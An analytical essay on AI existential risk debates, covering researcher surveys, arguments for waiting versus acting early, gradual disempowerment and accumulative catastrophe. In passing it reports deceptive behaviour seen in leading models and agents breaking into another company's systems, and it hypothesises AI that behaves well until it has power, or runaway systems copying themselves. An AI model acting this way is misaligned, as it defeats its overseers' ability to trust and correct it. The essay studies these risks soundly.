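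We cannot use the forecasters' success with elections or wars to decide whose estimate of a very rare event to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

Surveys cover a wider range of opinion than the views of a few famous people. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some people gave much higher figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that different wordings of the question gave similar medians, with one reaching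 10 percent.

Even consistent answers can mislead if the respondents don't represent the field. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, refused because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field was.

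Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that most of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a University College London survey were not focused on extinction. That is compatible with a 5 percent estimate, since people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else. Opinion may also have shifted. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

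Another objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI research attracts people who already believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. But people who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to help build it, which has the opposite effect on opinion in the field. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

AI developers also have commercial interests. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world may impress investors, and it may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the fear was "not a marketing stunt". In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

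Resigning is a sacrifice, so Coxon's decision is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Companies also rarely say their own products might be catastrophic. The makers of leaded petrol and asbestos denied that their products were dangerous, and had plenty to gain from doing so. AI companies may gain from some warnings, but they also risk lawsuits and strict laws. Their interests are a reason to examine their claims, but don't settle whether those claims are true.

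### A dataset of past warnings

Marcel2, a user of an online effective altruism forum, proposed in *Marcel2's quick takes* that researchers replace competing anecdotes with evidence by listing past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe to society. For each claim, they would record whether the people making it were also building the technology, and whether their reasoning could have survived scrutiny at the time. Marcel2 thought this was worth up to $20,000 and might take about two months.

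Nobody seems to have compiled a record of how often predictions of technological catastrophe came true. AI Impacts keeps a list of "warning signs" from the history of other technologies, but it was not meant for this purpose. It lists events, such as accidents, that activists used to show that a technology was risky.

Two months looks optimistic, because it can be hard to tell an averted danger from a false alarm. Marcel2 also wanted the dataset to answer AI sceptics, so the dataset would be more convincing if sceptics helped write the scoring rules before anyone knew the result.

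Even a careful dataset would contain very few extinction warnings from people who understood the technology. It could be much more useful for estimating how often builders raise false alarms about smaller dangers. That estimate would replace one of the guesses in the calculation above, if builders are about as reliable when they warn of extinction as when they warn of accidents.

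## If change is gradual, is there a reason to act early?

People who agree that AI will change the world gradually can still disagree about what to do now. Some who expect AI to cause serious problems think most of the work on those problems should wait. They argue that people will later understand the problems better and have more money to spend on them, which is a separate argument from the one about past false alarms.

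### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson makes the fullest case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He assumes that AI will develop as energy and transport did, with many competing firms selling similar systems that improve no faster than customers can find uses for them. He expects AI to slowly take over roles such as employee, supplier or soldier. People already harm one another through these roles, but competition limits the harm. For example, an employee can leave a bad employer, and every army has to reckon with other armies. Hanson thinks competition will keep limiting the harm, because a clever AI will have other AIs as rivals and people will have AI advisers.

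Hanson treats loss of control the same way. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. He compares this to a coup, and thinks the usual protections against disloyal managers and generals are mostly good enough. Where a runaway machine could hurt bystanders, as a car or plane could, he would rely on liability insurance.

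Hanson also argues for delaying research on controlling AI, because engineers have usually needed to know in detail how a system works before they could control it, and because money invested now will pay for more research later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that after years of early warnings, the public would ignore the danger when it became acute.

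Hanson makes an exception for the case where AI arrives in one great leap. If that leap were equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of it coming next year would be half a percent. He grants that this would be high enough to justify starting now, since nobody could do anything after the leap. But he expects many small steps, which people would see coming. He is puzzled by researchers who also reject the sudden leap but still treat early work on control as urgent.

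Hanson's argument works well for the taxi firm, which suffers from the fault and can fix it. Competition gives less protection to people who are neither buying nor selling. People breathed the lead from other people's cars whatever petrol they bought themselves. Rival AI systems may also share a weakness. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many products rely on one AI model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. Insurance also couldn't compensate for the loss of civilisation as it can for a plane crash.

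The comparison with the year 1000 depends on how far away advanced AI is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century off. He wanted serious work to begin once people had real systems to study, not after a disaster, and people now have some of those systems. Researchers have seen deceptive behaviour in leading models, and some of OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. Someone could accept most of Hanson's reasoning and conclude that serious work should start now.

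### The Englishman in 1780

Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raised a different doubt. He accepted that AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but denied that this alone makes it a good thing to work on. He argued that someone who cares about the distant future needs leverage, which means finding something that could go either way, will have lasting effects, and has better and worse outcomes that people can tell apart in advance. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today, for example, could hardly have known what to do.

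Garfinkel went through three ways in which AI might offer such leverage:

- **War.** AI might make war between great powers more likely, but nobody had studied this enough to know. Even a fairly large war might not change the distant future.
- **Lock-in.** Decisions about AI might last for centuries. But few past decisions have lasted that long, apart from some about major religions, and it is hard to judge what would suit people in a very different world.
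- **Accidents.** The published arguments about catastrophic accidents relied heavily on thought experiments in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others and then receives a badly chosen goal. In practice, Garfinkel noted, developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is gaining its abilities.

He did not conclude that people should wait. He thought no other way of improving the distant future offered much certainty either, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety and governance with the very long term in mind. He considered the field "head and shoulders above most areas" because there were plausible ways to help. But he wanted people to examine the arguments for it more closely before committing a large share of their resources.

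The example of 1780 is strongest against attempts to steer history in detail. Preventing extinction requires less foresight, because the effects of success last and people can know that survival is better without guessing which laws would suit their descendants. They still need a method that works. Early action can also do a lot of good without changing the distant future. If the US government had paid for independent research on leaded petrol in 1925, it might have spared several generations of children from lead exposure.

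### Earning trust in small jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor also use the Industrial Revolution to argue against looking too far ahead. When it began, they write, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They therefore describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and don't try to predict what comes after it. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they think people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once that world arrives.

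They also expect organisations to filter out dangerous systems by requiring an AI to prove reliable in less important decisions before it makes important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. The history of self-driving cars supports this view. The technology took more than two decades to develop, and Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, overtook more reckless rivals. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

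A harder problem is a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do as it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to look for signs of deception, and add defences outside the system in case they miss something.

This filter protects people only if organisations use it and if a system's behaviour in small jobs predicts its behaviour in large ones. It failed in one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been copying the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan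 and Kapoor cite such failures to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly, but hospitals were already using this tool on patients before anyone found the fault. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, and a commander who fears that an enemy will deploy first may not wait for a long safety record.

### A test of timing

Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect people to have enough time between noticing a problem and needing the solution. We can write this as a condition. Let *S* be the date of the first clear sign, meaning evidence that persuades the people who have the power to act. Let *L* be the last moment at which a remedy would still prevent the worst of the harm. Finding the remedy takes time *F*, and getting it to everyone who needs it takes time *D*. Waiting for the sign works if

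*L* − *S* > *F* + *D*

and if society can survive the failures that happen in the meantime.

The table applies the condition to two invented cases.

| | Shopping agents that buy the wrong things | AI that helps criminals attack hospital computers |
|---|---|---|
| First clear sign | Customers complain | A laboratory finds the ability in tests |
| Last useful moment | Shops have rebuilt their business around the agents | Criminals get a similar model |
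| Time between them | 10 years | 4 months |
| Time to find a remedy | 2 years | 3 months |
| Time to spread it | 4 years | 18 months |
| Result | 4 years to spare | 17 months too late |

Waiting is sensible with the shopping agents, because each mistake does little harm and customers have every reason to report it. In the hospital case, the defenders would be late even if AI took thirty years to spread through the economy, because criminals can use a model as soon as they have it. The four-month figure follows Kapoor and Narayanan's second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which puts the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To be ready, the hospitals would have to start 17 months before the laboratory's test, relying on a forecast.

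A country could survive these attacks, though some patients might die, so even a late remedy would be worth having. But a late remedy is useless if society cannot survive the first failure.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It always runs out, because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that first needs one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which atomic bombs needed less and less uranium. Governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

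Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently stop such abilities from spreading, but she supports short delays, which postpone the last moment when action is useful. Tests that predict dangerous abilities give the first clear sign earlier. Governments could use the buffer between the two to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that can help a novice make a known disease agent.

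She does not promise that this will be enough. Several threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also much less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

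Kapoor and Narayanan also see a reason to act early against misuse. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that lack good defences. If restricting access to AI delays misuse by only a few months, they argue, investing in resilience is urgent. They would start strengthening defences now, though they would wait before planning for superintelligence.

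### Saving the money for later

Hanson's arithmetic about investment is correct. Money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times as much, in 20 years. But if researchers' pay rises by 2 percent a year after inflation, that money will buy only about 1.8 times as much research.

Savings can also disappear. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation as one of the donors with a crucial role in reducing the risk from AI. Less than three weeks later, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt.

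The philosopher Toby Ord compared early and late work in a 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His main reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If early work were half as useful, the hospitals in the example would need to start 34 months ahead to make up their 17 months. If it were a tenth as useful, they would need to start about 14 years ahead.

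But Ord also found reasons to start some kinds of work early. Changing direction and training people both help more the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later, a much higher return than money earns in a bank. He concluded that people should begin by building general resources and working out what matters most, and leave most specialised research until later. This is close to Hanson's view, except that Ord would invest in people and knowledge as well as money.

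Ord later added a reason to do some specialised research early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra researcher will have made more difference. *Broad Timelines*, a later essay of his, argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. In 2014 he had relied on a survey whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That estimate left 26 years then and leaves only 14 today, so more of the specialised work is now due.

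More money can't always make up for a late start. Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to be in place before work on the next begins. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes four consecutive steps of three years each, and that the danger arrives in 30 years. A donor who saves for 20 years will have 2.65 times as much money but only 10 years left for 12 years of work. If the donor instead pays a small team to start now, the team can finish the four steps in year 12, and the donor can save the rest of the money for work that many people can do at once.

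Nobody knows how much AI safety research is like this. Ord was less sure of this point than of any other, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. Trammell (2026) offers evidence about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the project, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but it does not shorten an experiment in which each calculation has to wait for the one before.

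This weakens the hope that AI will do the safety research quickly once the danger is clear. But the same limit applies to research that makes AI more powerful, and could slow that too. Starting early matters most if safety research has more steps that must be done in order than the research it has to keep up with.

Economic models have not settled how fast donors should spend. Cook and Corlouer asked what share of their money donors should spend each year to give advanced AI the best chance of turning out well. Their answers ranged from about 5 to 35 percent, while donors were then spending 3 percent at most. The highest rate applied if advanced AI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe. In their model, a clear warning shortly before AI arrived made success more likely, but it was also a reason to spend more beforehand. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents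 a rival model in which the best rate is no more than 5 percent a year even if AI comes soon, though its author says the model is wrong. The gap between the models is a reason not to rely on either for an exact figure.

### When the remedy takes longer than the technology

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Hanson's interview in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019). He agreed that there would be far more to do once people knew what kind of AI they were building, but argued that this doesn't mean there is little to do now. He said researchers could already study how to make future AI safe, assuming developers build it with methods like today's, or define what it would mean for an AI to stay within a limited task.

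Byrnes's main argument is that making advanced AI safe may take longer than building it. If building it takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, people will have it for five years before they can make it safe, however smooth the progress is. He describes how this could happen over a decade or two. Each year AI systems get out of control in worse ways, and everyone can see the problem but doesn't know how to fix it. People propose many remedies, but some don't work and others make the AI less useful. Some countries regulate, while developers elsewhere hope that a more capable AI will understand people better and so behave better. The previous year's runaway systems are still copying themselves across the internet.

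The five years are an assumption, and Hanson could reply that customers would refuse to buy machines that kept causing accidents. That is likely when the buyer suffers the damage, but less so when most of it falls on other people or when a government thinks it is in an arms race. Early steamboat boiler explosions fit Byrnes's story better than Hanson's, because crews could see the danger for decades before they had an effective remedy, and they kept the boats running.

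Byrnes also thinks the time to make some important choices is already passing. Some AI designs may be much harder to control than others. He thinks it is fairly easy to persuade researchers to abandon a design while it is decades from success, but he doubts that the whole world would agree not to run working code once it is on the internet. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and Byrnes's argument assumes that researchers can learn enough about a design while it is still easy to drop.

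Sometimes the last good chance to act comes before any sign of harm. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligent AI. Before either country has won the race, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, and better AI may not speed that up much.

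Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that some problems can wait. For example, if AI will soon make finding new drugs much faster, there is less reason to pay people to search by hand today. Forethought recommends preparing now for problems that will arrive before AI can help solve them, and for those where it will be too late to act by then. It is writing about very rapid change, but a slow transition can also remove options before the harm becomes visible.

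### Good experience with weaker systems

A gradual start can make people careless. Suppose people use AI for ten years and see only minor accidents. They would be right to conclude that those systems were fairly safe, and they would come to depend on them. But that record would cover only systems that were too weak to do much damage or were easy to correct. A regulator who then wanted to limit a more powerful generation would face ten years of good experience and many businesses that could not work without AI.

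Hanson also fears complacency, but for the opposite reason. He worries that people will stop listening because too many warnings came too early. Both could happen. A serious but limited accident might instead lead to strict rules, as steamboat explosions did, but nobody can count on an accident of that size.

Some faults in an AI system may stay hidden until the system is powerful. A long clean record in small jobs is reassuring only if later jobs resemble the earlier ones. A cashier who plans to steal only once he has the keys to the safe may have a perfect record until then. Similarly, if an AI can tell when it has real power, its record in small jobs is weak evidence of what it will do with that power. The first clear sign of a fault would then come very late, perhaps too late for action to help.

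Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can look inside the system, which no employer can do with a cashier. If that works, it could provide the missing sign. But researchers have to develop and test methods for doing this before organisations rely on them for important decisions, so this answer is itself a reason to start work early. The remaining dispute is over how hard the problem is and how many people should work on it.

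### Safer does not mean safe without effort

Many people who worry about AI still think a slow takeoff would be safer than a fast one. It would leave more time for testing and for governments to act, and researchers could use each generation of systems to help check the next. A small change to a system people already understand is also less likely than a huge one to produce a nasty surprise.

Some of this work will be much easier near the end, when researchers have powerful systems to study. That is one argument for saving effort until then, and perhaps for pausing late instead of early. Bostrom (2026) modelled when introducing superintelligent AI would be best for people alive today, many of whom it might save from death. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause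 could do more harm than good. Acting early therefore need not mean slowing AI down now. Even a brief, late pause would be more useful if researchers had already worked out what to test.

Much of the benefit of gradual change depends on what people do with the time. Suppose, for example, that a single leap to very powerful AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If people cover the same distance in ten steps and check each one well enough to keep its risk to 1 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent. If better preparation halves the risk of each step, the total falls to about 5 percent. But if nobody uses the time between steps and each carries a 2 percent risk, the total is about 18 percent, almost as high as for the single leap.

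## Can a gradual transition end in permanent catastrophe?

A gradual transition is safer than a sudden one only if people can still check each step and change course. Two recent accounts of AI risk describe how people could gradually lose the ability to correct what has gone wrong, even though no early step looks catastrophic.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

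The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, states and other large institutions now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate choices and partly because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
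4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If this continues, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to secure even what they need to live.

A gradual transition could end in permanent catastrophe without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone. In the economy, for example, a company replaces its accountants with AI because the AI is cheaper, and its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. As AI replaces more workers, people earn less and buy less, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

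Until now, ideas, songs and news stories have spread only if people made them and passed them on. AI can produce them more cheaply, fit them to each person's tastes, and provide companionship. Ideas could then spread because they hold people's attention or suit the AI systems that pass them on, even if they are bad for people.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. On this view, democracy spread partly because countries that educated their people and gave them a say had richer economies and stronger armies. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. It would also have less to fear from them. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons might not need their cooperation.

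Each of these choices can make sense to the person who makes it. A minister who lets AI draft a complicated law may get a better law sooner, though the next minister may find that nobody in the department can draft one without AI.

People normally use one kind of influence to protect another. For example, workers who lost their jobs could vote for a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. But the companies could spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and winning over the public. Even if the tax passed, people who had once lived on wages would depend entirely on the state as the state came to need them less.

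### Why the loss could be permanent

In *Position*, the version of the paper published at a machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", mainly because people would have lost the means of reversing it. A strike works because the employer loses output, and a tax revolt works because the government needs the money. Neither would achieve much if machines did the work and generated the tax revenue.

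Competition also makes it hard to go back. A country that returned important jobs to people could fall behind its rivals, so its leaders might refuse even if they regretted the change. By then, much else would also depend on AI, as it now does on fossil fuels.

The timing test for waiting treated the time needed for a remedy as fixed, but that time grows if people are losing influence. Suppose people have full influence in year 0 and it halves every ten years. A reform takes 5 years with full influence, 10 with half and 20 with a quarter, and it comes too late if it is finished after year 30. If people start in year 10, they finish in year 20. If they start in year 20, they finish in year 40, ten years too late. If they had kept their full influence, they could have started in year 20 and finished in year 25. The numbers are invented, but they show how people can have decades of warning and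 still start too late.

### A storm of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A "decisive" risk is that of a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

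Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

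Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have repaired the grids and recovered.

| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
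|---|---|---|---|
| What causes it | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited harm | Companies, governments and individuals who choose AI over people |
| How it unfolds | Suddenly | Slow weakening, then a collapse | Slow loss of influence, perhaps with no collapse |
| Why people cannot recover | The system can defeat any resistance | The institutions that would organise a recovery have failed | Institutions still work, but no longer need people |

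Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how a crisis could become global, but not why it would be permanent. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. Connections spread vaccines and money as well as disease. Showing that a collapse would be existential would require some further reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

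Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had spread through American stock markets over several years. That day, one large sale set off rapid selling by other programs, which briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion of market value. The crash shows that a technology can spread slowly and still fail suddenly. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is poor evidence that such a failure could be permanent.

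### The missing premise

The slow-transition argument depends on people being able to correct problems that appear gradually. Kulveit and colleagues think people could do so in the past partly because institutions needed them. Steamboat owners needed passengers, members of Congress needed votes, and nineteenth-century factory owners needed workers, even though they paid them badly. The argument holds only if people stay necessary in this way, a premise Kulveit and colleagues reject.

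Kasirzadeh rejects a related premise, that society recovers between harms. On both accounts, it is therefore doubtful that people will still be able to act through their institutions while they learn from their mistakes, as they did with boilers and cars. Neither account depends on a fast takeoff. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the more general point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

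Even without a guarantee, people might keep their influence for other reasons, such as laws, habits or the wishes of those who own the machines. They might also see the danger early and refuse to go along with it.

### Resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts leave out this refusal. He says all the feedback in them is reinforcing, so that each loss makes the next more likely. In real societies, harm also provokes people to oppose its cause. He thinks both accounts treat people as onlookers while technology determines what happens to them, and he names several ways people could change the outcome.

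The first is interpretation. People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people might blame AI for job losses that had other causes, and politicians would have to respond to that belief.

Beliefs can then lead people to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects an opposing movement of people whose income depends on AI.

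Early choices can also shape a technology for a long time. For example, Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with an act of Parliament in 1846. Decisions about how to train AI models, or whether to let anyone download them, could have similarly long effects. Countries will make different choices. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may soften the shock of job losses, while China's government can control both AI and what people hear about it. Permanent disempowerment everywhere would require all these different choices to lead to the same outcome.

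Finally, some people may grow attached to AI and come to prefer it as a companion, while others may come to hate it and rebel. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that could not speak, and turned to the robots for comfort when separated from their mothers. But psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back.

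Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI begins to transform the world beyond recognition. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might force governments to stop it, and their belief would then have prevented the takeover.

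This is a serious gap in the two accounts, though Jedlička overstates it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes local recoveries, and she argues that society starts with some capacity to correct itself, which weakens over time. Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes would also make disempowerment more likely. Attachment to AI, early choices that are hard to reverse, and a political movement of people whose income depends on AI would help entrench it.

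His historical examples also come from a time when people were necessary. Even then, the Luddites lost, after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers did better, since threshing machines did not return in their former numbers for some time. But the government still needed human soldiers to defeat the Luddites, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

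The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while people can still stop working and politicians still need their votes. The idea of a social singularity suggests that people might act on what they expect, before they lose their influence. But Jedlička does not predict that they would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier traps may not be as lucky with machines more intelligent than people. He grants that people could lose control for good.

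### Serious without being existential

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could do great harm without any takeover. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists dangers including mass surveillance, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They write that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter far more than catastrophic accidents, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests. They compare their position to Kasirzadeh's but note that her scenario still depends heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism".

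They nevertheless think such harms are "unlikely to be existential". Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and miserable cities but also gave rise to socialism as a response. They also expect people to stay in control of important decisions. If so, people will keep the influence they need to push back, but if AI replaces them in those decisions too, the precedent is much less reassuring. They support their forecast of continued human control with evidence about how organisations adopt technology today, which is weaker evidence about a world where AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply.

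Another reply is that people would still own the machines. Someone with shares in AI companies could live well without working, and a government could give shares to every citizen. This could work, and it is probably the strongest practical answer to the economic part of the argument. But ownership means little unless a state enforces it, so the shares would protect people only as long as those who controlled the courts and police had some reason to uphold their ownership.

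People who take gradual disempowerment seriously disagree about whether to call it an existential threat. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". Another would accept it if a better and smarter system took over from people. In a discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* on the same forum, one of its authors argues that it also matters because people who have already handed over much of their influence may be less able to resist an AI system that tries to take the rest.

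Robin Hanson, who would leave most work on AI risk until later, thinks the worry is really about change in general. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he wrote that part of the fear of AI is "simply fear of change", made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like. By his account, someone who likes the present and cannot tell where change will lead could ask the world to stop changing, or could ask for a central power strong enough to control change worldwide, which would bring its own dangers. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a 2025 post that Vasco Grilo republished in 2026, objects that a well-known argument for expecting AI to have alien values would apply to any change.

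This is a good objection to anyone who fears the future only because its inhabitants will think differently. A medieval monk would dislike much of modern life, but most of us do not think he should have been able to veto it. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who point to a specific difference between AI and earlier changes. The monk's successors were human, and their rulers still needed them. Hanson could answer that power passing to artificial descendants is no worse than power passing to human ones. That disagreement is about values, so it cannot be settled by historical evidence.

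### Groups that lost their place for good

A reader in the LessWrong discussion wanted more historical parallels than the paper offered. Close parallels are hard to find because no large group of people has ever become unnecessary to everyone else. The paper's central warning is therefore untested. In some cases, though, one group has stopped needing another.

Around the Great Lakes, French and British traders wanted furs from Native peoples, and both empires wanted Native allies in war. The historian Richard White has described how this gave Native nations bargaining power for more than a century. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting them against the United States, and the fur trade mattered less to American settlers, who wanted farmland. In 1830 Congress passed a law to move eastern nations beyond the Mississippi, despite treaties that had recognised their land. Reservations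 today cover roughly 2 percent of the United States.

*Defeatism as Disempowerment* rejects the comparison between colonisation and AI. It says the colonisers had already decided to eliminate Native peoples, so nothing those peoples did could have changed the outcome, whereas people can still choose to keep humans involved in decisions about AI. That choice is important, because nobody has to build machines that make people unnecessary. But the claim about the colonisers is too simple, since their behaviour varied with how much they needed Native allies. Epidemics had also killed a large part of the Native population, so we can't tell how much of the outcome came from colonists no longer needing them. The case does show that legal rights may not survive a large shift in power.

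The English landed aristocracy lost its dominance more gently. Cheap American grain lowered the income from its estates after the 1870s, Parliament gave more people the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. The aristocrats never regained their position, although they had held most of the formal power when the decline began. Yet many of their descendants live comfortably, and most other people gained. A permanent loss of power can therefore be harmless if the new rulers respect the losers' rights. Here the new rulers were fellow citizens who relied on the same courts.

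Countries that live on oil are the closest precedent for a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kuwait and Qatar provide generous public services without taxing their citizens' wages, and those citizens have limited political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while growing rich from it. Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. These cases suggest that a state can treat people well without needing their taxes, and that it helps to have strong institutions first. These governments still need people to staff their ministries and armies, however.

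Kulveit and colleagues also draw on research by MacInnes and others, who argue that some technologies have favoured unequal states. This can happen without anyone planning it, as it did with the spread of farming. Skeletons show that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, and rulers could tax stored grain, so farming states grew and pushed hunter-gatherers onto poorer land. Most farmers lived under unequal rule for thousands of years. The loss was not permanent for them, since their descendants eventually became much richer, but many of the hunter-gatherer societies never recovered.

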